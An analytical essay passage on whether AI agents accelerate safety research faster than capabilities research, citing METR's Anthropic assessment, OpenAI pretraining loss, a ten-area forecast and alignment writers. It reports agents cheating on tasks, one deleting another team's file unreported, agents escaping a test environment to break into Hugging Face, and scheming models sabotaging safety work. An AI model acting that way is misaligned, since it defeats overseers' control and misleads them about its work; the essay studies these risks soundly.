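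Anthropic's other test measured judgement, which Leike expected to be the scarce skill. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, the company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

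These were moments when the person had gone wrong, so an alternative had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. How often Claude would beat researchers overall depends on how common each kind of moment is. If researchers go wrong at one moment in five and make strong moves at the rest, the two results imply that Claude would win about 29% of the time. It would win half the time only if researchers went wrong at about 68% of moments, which would be a high error rate for professionals.

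The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because each model was tested on the same moments, but it is still uncertain. With 129 cases, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way for each score, and the judge was another Claude, which may give higher scores to the sort of answer Claude gives. Still, a model can be useful without beating a researcher on average. If it can warn researchers who are about to take a detour, and they can recognise good advice, they will waste fewer days.

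Anthropic argues that capabilities research can speed up a great deal even if Claude never develops good judgement. It says that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most of the progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is already very good at this. If so, the skill that Leike thought was scarce in alignment matters less for capabilities, at least between major ideas. But Anthropic's staff have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

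### From faster researchers to faster models

Making researchers four times as productive speeds up model progress by less than four times, because experiments also need computing power. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly a 40x productivity gain, about ten times what the company observed. Redwood's author thinks 40x would far more than double progress and guesses that about 5x would be enough. The author also understands a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about 8x.

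A simple formula makes these positions easier to compare. If progress rises as a fixed power k of the labour speed-up, each estimate of the speed-up needed to double progress determines k, and k determines the effect of any other speed-up.

| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | k | Progress if labour is 4x as fast | Progress if labour is 12x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (Redwood Research's guess) | 0.43 | 1.8x | 2.9x |
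| 8x (AI Futures Project's model) | 0.33 | 1.6x | 2.3x |
| 40x (Anthropic's estimate) | 0.19 | 1.3x | 1.6x |

The table uses the staff's self-estimates without adjusting them, and they are probably too high. Redwood's author doubts the 4x figure because, if it were true, the author would expect very powerful AI much sooner.

Later evidence seems to support a larger effect than Anthropic first assumed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. If AI produced at least most of that acceleration, it did so long before anyone at Anthropic claimed to work 40 times as fast.

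### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from August to October, and that Anthropic did not pay METR for the work. The team interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

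The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, this score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, which would make the later improvement look too large.

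A faster pace is not the same as c, because something other than AI might have caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

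That guess allows a rough estimate of c. If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. That makes c 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the current pace is only 1.3, c is about 1.2, and if it is 3, c is about 2.1. These figures may be slightly low because they leave out any help AI was already giving in the earlier period. In the illustration where safety work needs 48 months and dangerous capability is 60 months away, a c of 1.7 means that safety work would have to speed up by about a third to finish in time.

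Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and a company that wants to slow its rivals should be careful with such information. But the removals mean the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

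*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, offers a rival explanation. It points out that the best available models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025, which may simply be the effect of Anthropic adopting the same technique a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were not good enough at the time.

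Epoch AI also finds that progress on several measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused on those conditions in recent training. This fits nostalgebraist's account of 2024. It doesn't settle what happened at Anthropic in 2026, where METR saw scores for unreleased models that made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. If nostalgebraist is right, though, METR's 80% is too high and c could be close to 1.

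METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

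### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a record that doesn't depend on what its staff think of their own speed. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare models by how well they predict text. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Researchers then test it on N tokens of text it has never seen. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, the loss is:

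L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

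*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham wrote for METR in 2026, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

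Reading this as c = 7 would be a mistake, because the record shows almost no progress from 2023 to 2025 and is therefore a poor baseline for judging how much faster research became in 2026. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

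Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss has broken its trend while two broader capability indices have not. The note suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts text better may gain less than expected once it has room to reason at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research.

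The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the loss without any change in skill. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the whole pattern, and a change of tokens in 2024 could hardly produce a break in 2026. But even a perfect measurement would not show what caused the acceleration, because larger training runs, better data, more effort on pretraining and help from AI agents would all lower the loss.

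Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. A developer would need five or six months to get from 0.76 to that range at the recent rate, compared with about three years at the earlier rate. Pachocki also thinks a burst of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Each advance of that kind would shorten K, the time left before dangerous capability.

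### Better algorithms or more computing power

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Such progress includes any improvement in method that gets more capability out of the same computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. If models improved mainly because companies bought more chips, coding agents would have little effect on the pace of progress.

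This counts against premise 3, because finding better algorithms is research that depends on the coding and experimental skills a domain lead would improve. It also fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But Kaplan's statement is about what improved the models, and doesn't show how much of the algorithmic work AI did. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since both people and agents need it to find out which ideas work. Without chips for their experiments, a large supply of agents would soon have little to do.

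Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI speeds up its capabilities research. In October 2026, the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

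The company may have changed its mind, or an executive promoting new models may have spoken more freely than the staff who analysed the data. Both statements could also be true. Improvements tend to get harder to find as a field matures, so a steady rate of progress may take more and more work. If AI supplies the extra work, it can be essential to the latest gains without making the trend steeper. In that case c is above 1 at Google DeepMind, because the lab would have slowed down without AI. METR's comparison between Anthropic's present and past could miss some of AI's contribution for the same reason.

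Google DeepMind's steady index is still a useful check on Anthropic's figures. Both companies let AI write most of their code, but only Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace. A high share of AI-written code is therefore not enough by itself to cause a large acceleration. The difference might come from better agents, the way each company organises its research, or Anthropic's late start with reasoning models.

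### Whether safety or capabilities teams gained more

None of the figures in Favaro and Clark's essay separates safety researchers from capabilities researchers. The poll of 130 people covered research teams across the company, and the count of merged code includes work by product engineers. A median of 4x could mean that both groups gained equally or that one gained 6x and the other 2x, and the ratio condition would give very different results in those two cases. METR's estimate covers only how fast the models become more capable, so it does not measure s.

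METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic has proposed to report its own compute allocation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this among three measures for the public to follow, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Compute allocation doesn't measure how much faster each team works with the resources it gets.

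A breakdown by team would also require someone to decide which work counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt a definition for use in limits on computing power. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which work improves capabilities, and they prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities research so that companies can't escape a limit by relabeling their work. Under that rule, some research by a company's safety staff would count as capabilities research.

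A rough comparison would be much easier to get. Anthropic could split the answers to its March poll by team, or ask people in each team to do similar tasks with and without Claude. Safety researchers might overestimate their own speed, as their colleagues do, but if both groups did so by the same proportion, the error would cancel out of s/c.

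## Which field gains more from the same agents

Without separate speed-up figures for safety and capabilities teams, any comparison of the two fields has to rest on the kind of work each involves. Seven properties seem to matter most in how well research suits AI agents.

### Seven properties of research

Agents help most where people can easily check the results. An agent can try a hundred ideas overnight, but this speeds up a field only if someone can tell which ideas worked. A researcher can time a training run to see whether a change made it faster, but may have only arguments to go on when judging whether a new theory of agency is right.

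How much a field gains also depends on its mix of engineering and insight, because agents are better at writing and debugging code than at finding new ways to think about a problem. This doesn't always favour capabilities research. *automated ai r and d and ai alignment* points out that many alignment tasks are typical software and machine-learning engineering, such as writing complex code, using computing power and finding good training data.

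Agents also become able to complete short tasks before long ones, and they do better in fields with plenty of papers and open code to train on. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers the lack of such data a serious practical problem. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give agents feedback.

Computing power can limit the gain. If researchers already have more ideas than they have chips to test, extra agents mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas. The gain also depends on whether the agents can be trusted. A scheming AI, one that covertly pursues its own aims, might do capabilities research honestly but sabotage research that could expose it. Companies also have a commercial incentive to put staff and money into automating the work that improves their products.

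### Scoring ten research areas

One public forecast combines these seven properties into a score. The forecaster asked which areas of AI research would be first to advance ten times as fast as today, and rated five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on each property. A 10 means that the property makes the area very easy to speed up.

The ratings are judgements. The forecaster skimmed papers and AI-written summaries of each area, chose a rating, and averaged it with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving their own rating more weight. The exercise took about a week, and the forecaster warns that the conclusions are very uncertain.

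An area's score is a weighted average of its ratings. If wᵢ is the weight of a property and rᵢ the area's rating on it, then:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇)

For interpretability, the weighted ratings add up to 47.6, which divided by the total weight of 8.6 gives a score of 5.53. The average score is 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities, a gap of 1.24 points. The table shows where the gap comes from.

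| Property | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Points added to capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | 1.18 |
| Labour, not computing power, is scarce | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | 0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | 0.01 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | 0.30 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | 0.34 |
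| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | 0.08 |

Scores in the two fields overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. The highest scores went to agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent (7.35), and to more efficient training and use of models (7.09). Generating training data (6.22) and improving the later stages of training (6.21) came next. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, scored 5.78. These two safety areas and interpretability all scored higher than better algorithms for pretraining (5.37), which need enormous computing power to test. Scalable oversight (4.76) and alignment theory (4.04) scored lowest.

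### How much depends on the ratings

Feedback contributes most to the gap between the safety and capabilities areas. If the safety areas had the same average feedback rating as the capabilities areas, their overall average would rise from 5.21 to 6.39, close to the capabilities average of 6.45. Leaving feedback out also nearly closes the gap, with safety at 5.94 and capabilities at 6.02.

Computing power is the only property that strongly favours safety. Without it, safety's average falls to 4.03 and capabilities' average rises to 7.27. The weight on computing power would have to more than double, from 2.5 to about 5.4, for the two fields to score equally. Weighting all seven properties equally would widen the gap to 2.7 points, so the forecaster's weights are fairly favourable to safety.

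Because feedback and computing power nearly cancel out, most of the remaining gap comes from insight, scheming and commercial incentive. A company can do something about incentive. If a safety-focused lab worked as hard at automating safety research as other companies do at automating capabilities research, and this raised safety's incentive rating to match, safety's average would rise by 0.30 points, closing about a quarter of the gap. Removing scheming from the calculation would also leave capabilities ahead, by 0.94 points.

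These scores can't replace s and c in the ratio condition, because they rank how readily areas could speed up but don't measure by how much. A weighted average also lets a strength in one property make up for a weakness in another, which may not happen in practice. Alignment theory gets the maximum of 10 for needing little computing power and only 1.38 for feedback. But needing few chips doesn't help someone who has a thousand AI-written theories and can't tell which are right.

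Security work is missing from the ten areas, and its quick feedback would probably improve safety's average. But none of the seven properties covers security's main bottleneck, the time people need to review and install fixes.

### Task length and quantity

One commenter objected to the forecaster's almost equal ratings for task length in the two fields. Future agents might do very well at week-long tasks but fail at tasks that take months. To tell whether a new model is better than the last, capabilities researchers would then have to give it very long tasks and wait for the results, or find a quicker test that predicts them. Many safety experiments, however, would still be short.

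Alignment has an even longer natural test, which is to wait until an AI has enough power to take over and see whether it does. Safety researchers have never been able to use that test, as the commenter pointed out, so they already rely on quicker substitutes. The objection also doesn't apply to all capabilities work. Researchers who make an existing model cheaper to run don't need to measure its abilities again, and those who work on pretraining can use perplexity.

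Task length has a weight of 1.0, which is too small to reverse the forecast. Even if every safety area scored 10 on it and every capabilities area scored 1, capabilities would stay ahead by 0.19 points. But the commenter later decided that the real problem was feedback, which has a much larger weight. If the three capabilities areas without a ready-made quick test had only safety's average feedback rating, the gap would halve to 0.62 points. The objection weakens the forecast considerably, as long as capabilities researchers don't find good quick tests.

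Another commenter proposed an eighth property, the value of having a lot of mediocre work. A long list of mediocre ideas for improving pretraining isn't much use, but researchers in AI control need many examples of an attacker hiding a flaw in code, and these can be useful even if they would fool only an amateur. The forecaster agreed that a lot of mediocre work would help control research and tests for dangerous capabilities, though it would also help capabilities researchers who generate training data.

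### Research that is hard to check

Carlsmith's essay explains more fully why feedback differs between fields, dividing research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score, such as a model's loss when predicting text, has improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they need more judgement to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretation with further experiments or check it mathematically. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much forecasting of the distant future, they mainly have to think and argue.

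These categories depend on how people check the work, not on how much thought went into it. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of reaching agreement in the sciences and a much weaker one in philosophy and politics.

Capabilities research has many scores to improve and includes a fair amount of normal science. Alignment research includes both kinds of work, plus conceptual work. Experiments on how models hide their intentions are close to normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating them. He is more worried about automating the conceptual work, which includes identifying threats that no one can test yet, clarifying concepts such as agency, and judging whether the evidence as a whole supports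 the claim that a system is safe.

One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought even this was too optimistic about normal science. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found two answers, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would probably confirm both numbers. The commenter's explanation was that one group had misidentified what it was measuring. Researchers could test that explanation if an AI offered it, but if the AI reported no problems with a paper, they couldn't tell whether it had missed one.

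Carlsmith replied that capabilities research faces the same difficulty. A company that asks an AI for a better model design can test its suggestions, but can't be sure the AI hasn't missed a better one. This is a good answer to the narrow question of which field gains more, because a weakness that slows both fields needn't change s/c. The shared difficulty also gives companies a commercial reason to solve it. But Carlsmith warns that an unnoticed mistake in capabilities research may waste a training run, whereas one in a safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system. He adds that companies might automate capabilities research first and turn to harder-to-check fields only after their AI had become much more dangerous.

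Feedback on alignment research can also improve. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then testing whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. If they can, the same methods might help people supervise alignment research that they couldn't evaluate alone. Agents could run many experiments like this, so Carlsmith expects progress on the checkable parts of alignment to help with the rest.

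### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could do harm in alignment research even if none of them is scheming. They focus on tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If people train agents on such judgements, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of, including work with mistakes that people tend to miss. Most of the mistakes that remain after review will then be the kind reviewers are worst at catching.

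Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the AI that it is being tested. Later research may depend on arguments that people can't follow. As the amount of work to review grows, reviewers may spend less time on each result.

Combining good results can also lead to overconfidence. Suppose people initially think a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance is 33%. A company that treated those papers as independent would be far too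 confident, even if each paper's result were correct.

Human researchers also share assumptions, but copies of one AI model share training data, weights and often blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models acquire a personality. They also point out that a change in the AI under study can undermine many results at once. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this becomes unreliable.

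In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a misaligned system, once released, could cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the error.

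This matters for measuring s. If a safety team produces five times as many papers but some are wrong, its true speed-up is less than fivefold, and it might even fall behind if other researchers build on the wrong ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it, so its size is unclear. They propose measuring it by having agents hide errors in a collection of research papers and counting how many a second team can find with AI help.

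The two large Anthropic experiments avoided most of these difficulties by choosing problems with measurable results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to open-ended research that people struggle to supervise. They also point out that even good benchmark scores are only a proxy for how a model will behave in use.

### Convincing but wrong

The researchers John Wentworth and Abram Demski worry about a related failure, in which AI produces "slop", work that looks good but isn't. Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes Wentworth's account of how this could end in disaster. An AI company builds a system that can greatly speed up research, and its safety team asks it how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks convincing, and nobody can safely test it on a real superintelligence. The company adopts the plan, keeps improving its AI, and discovers the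 mistake too late.

Demski's examples came from mathematics. He had asked models to prove technical results, and the proofs looked plausible but assumed what they were meant to prove. With more capable models, he took longer to spot the error. These examples are now badly out of date, because AI has since produced important new results in mathematics and cryptography. But people or computers can check arguments in those fields step by step, and Demski's main concern is work that nobody can check so well.

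One commenter replied that an AI that produces slop is simply a weak AI, and asked why its ideas for improving itself would be any better than alignment ideas that sound good but don't work. Demski answered that people can quickly test whether a change makes an AI more capable in the short run. Most bad ideas fail that test and do no harm, but the dangerous ones pass it and cause trouble later, because long-term effects are much harder to test.

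Demski therefore prefers to distinguish short-term effects from long-term ones, rather than capabilities from safety. On this view, capabilities research still tends to have the advantage, since a developer can make a lot of progress by combining changes that work in the short run. But safety research with quick, reliable tests needn't lag behind. The August experiments on ten alignment failures are an example, though they tested only how the models behaved soon after training.

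The commenter also argued that slop isn't the real problem, because if AI can build more powerful AI before it can solve alignment, people will be in danger whether it gives them a wrong answer or none. Demski thinks an honest "I don't know" would be much better than a wrong answer, because it might persuade a company to stop. He concedes this depends on the company caring whether its own AI thinks it is safe to continue. For a safety-focused lab that does care, an agent's honesty about what it doesn't know may be worth more than a little extra skill.

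### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security startup published in December 2026, offers some direct evidence on how far people can trust current agents. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and doing something off limits. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

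The results for eight of the 20 models are below. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
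| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A safety team's choice of agent therefore greatly affects how much cheating it can expect. If these rates applied to an alignment experiment with 150 scored attempts, there would be about one case of cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra, six from either Claude model and 94 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates may not apply, since research tasks differ from the everyday ones in the test, but the lowest are in the same range as the 2.4% that Chen and colleagues detected among their own agents.

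Low rates of misbehavior on tests don't rule out serious incidents. In July, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic research published in August found that models that learn to cheat during training can later misbehave more seriously.

Cheating is a problem for capabilities research too. An agent that fakes a faster training method wastes the company's time, but engineers will probably find out when they try to use the method. An agent that fakes an improvement in honesty may be harder to catch, because the new model could pass the same flawed test and then behave badly somewhere else. Gray Swan's test also can't measure the unintentional mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues, so a model could have a cheating rate of zero and still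 make errors that its reviewers miss.

### Labour and computing power

The main argument that safety gains more is that safety research depends less on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make a version of this argument in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which discusses how people might eventually let AI systems manage the risks from AI. For this to go well, the systems must make difficult judgements well and faithfully pursue what people want, even when nobody can check their work. Greenblatt and Stastny expect extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, to help research on these qualities more than it helps capabilities research.

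They also consider how much extra effort this work will require, which might be very little or ten times what a company puts into making its AI more capable. If they are right about labour, they expect and hope that the burden will lighten as AI makes thinking plentiful while chips remain scarce. This expectation excludes alignment research whose only purpose is to prevent serious misalignment such as scheming.

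The power rule from the discussion of Anthropic's productivity shows what the claim would mean if it held for safety research generally. Suppose that multiplying research labour by M speeds up safety by M to the power kₛ and capabilities by M to the power k꜀. Then:

s/c = M^(kₛ − k꜀)

The AI Futures Project's estimate for capabilities corresponds to k꜀ = 1/3. There is no similar estimate for safety, so this example uses kₛ = 0.6. If AI makes labour in both fields four times as productive, safety speeds up by a factor of 2.3 and capabilities by 1.6. If it makes labour twelve times as productive, the factors are 4.4 and 2.3. As long as kₛ is larger than k꜀, safety's relative advantage grows as agents improve.

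This assumes that agents are equally useful in both fields, which is doubtful because safety research is hard to check. Suppose capabilities researchers can use all of a twelvefold increase in labour, but mistakes and slow reviews reduce safety's gain to the equivalent of a threefold increase. Safety then speeds up by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.3 for capabilities. With these numbers, the two fields speed up equally when safety gets the equivalent of a fourfold increase, so safety could lose about two-thirds of its labour to errors and still keep pace. Good evidence on how much agent-written research survives careful checking would therefore help considerably to settle the dispute.

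A high kₛ has some support. The August experiments used little computing power, and Chen and colleagues say that researchers' time still limits progress on problems like these. Carlsmith also thinks alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. But he warns that if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce schemers, safety researchers would have to test other ways of pretraining, and their experiments could then need a lot of computing power too.

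### Unexplored problems in a young field

Safety research may also have more easy problems left. Frontier labs have already made the easy improvements to their training code. Fewer people have worked on alignment, and many of its smaller problems may have gone unsolved mainly for lack of time. If so, the same agent should achieve more on alignment at first. The ten-area forecast's ratings don't account for how many easy problems remain in each area.

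The August results fit this explanation, because the agents made quick progress mainly by combining or refining published ideas. But a young field has less published work for agents to draw on. In the forecast, safety scores only 3.25 for data and capabilities scores 6.80, although data has so little weight that the gap hardly affects the result.

Any advantage from easy problems would shrink as agents solved them, perhaps quickly if the agents were very productive. New models would bring some new problems. For example, Chen and colleagues expect to need harder benchmarks as models improve. Solving small problems may also have little effect on when safety work is ready if serial work limits the pace, as Soares argues.

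## Whether safety-useful skills can be advanced on their own

An AI model's skills can improve at different rates. Current agents write code well but are much less reliable at judging arguments that nobody can test. This difference tends to favour capabilities research, where feedback is better. A developer could try to correct this by training models in the skills that alignment research lacks most. That would help only if the training raised safety's speed-up factor, s, by a larger percentage than the capabilities factor, c.

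### The missing skills

Conceptual reasoning is the usual candidate for a safety-useful skill that could be advanced on its own. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an announcement from November 2025, uses the term for reasoning about questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one. For example, a company can't determine by experiment how much evidence it should demand before it trusts a model to design its successor. Conceptual reasoning is needed for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy.

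In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) argues that judgement, not technical execution, is now the main bottleneck in alignment research. Researchers have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which questions matter. For instance, someone who fears that models behave well only under observation has to decide what would count as a model believing that nobody is watching. Africa thinks AI can suggest ways to make a worry precise but can't yet judge whether a suggestion captures the original worry. In March 2026, Africa considered this unlikely to change within 18 months.

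Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), a team at Redwood Research and Anthropic, make the case for training safety-useful skills selectively in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They argue that once models match human experts at work that reduces AI risk, the models' output might far exceed what people produce unaided. It therefore matters a lot whether models reach that level before or after they gain dangerous skills. Companies train models mostly where data is abundant and feedback is reliable, so conceptual skills tend to lag.

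In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on philosophy and AI risk, hopes that AI systems with good strategic judgement could help arrange a pause in AI development, instead of solving alignment themselves. Dai says this works only if the systems are already aligned, and warns that better strategic skill could make matters worse.

One critic of the idea expects AI companies, which probably don't want a pause, to win any contest of AI-assisted lobbying because they have the best models and the most computing power. A defender answers that developers should train models to judge whether a pause is wise rather than to persuade people, since better judgement mostly helps whichever side is right.

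### What an AI needs before handoff

Greenblatt and Stastny want these skills for a more demanding purpose. In an essay for Redwood Research, they consider what AI systems must be like before people can hand them virtually all the work of building aligned successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. They focus on a company that has to do this quickly, though they would much prefer it to have more time.

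Besides being aligned, the systems would need strong general abilities, including enough skill to automate AI research and development. They would also need to handle messy conceptual work, anticipate safety problems and make good strategic decisions with little evidence. Greenblatt and Stastny add wisdom, by which they mean forming sound beliefs even when feedback is poor or absent.

The first systems don't have to be perfect if they are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so, since each generation can then correct some of the faults of the one before. Greenblatt and Stastny call the range of adequate starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. People could also compensate for a particular weakness, for example by making the strategic choices themselves until a later system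 can take over. Given a good start, Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively put the chance that the systems would manage the risks above 90%, even with a lead of only about a month over outside dangers.

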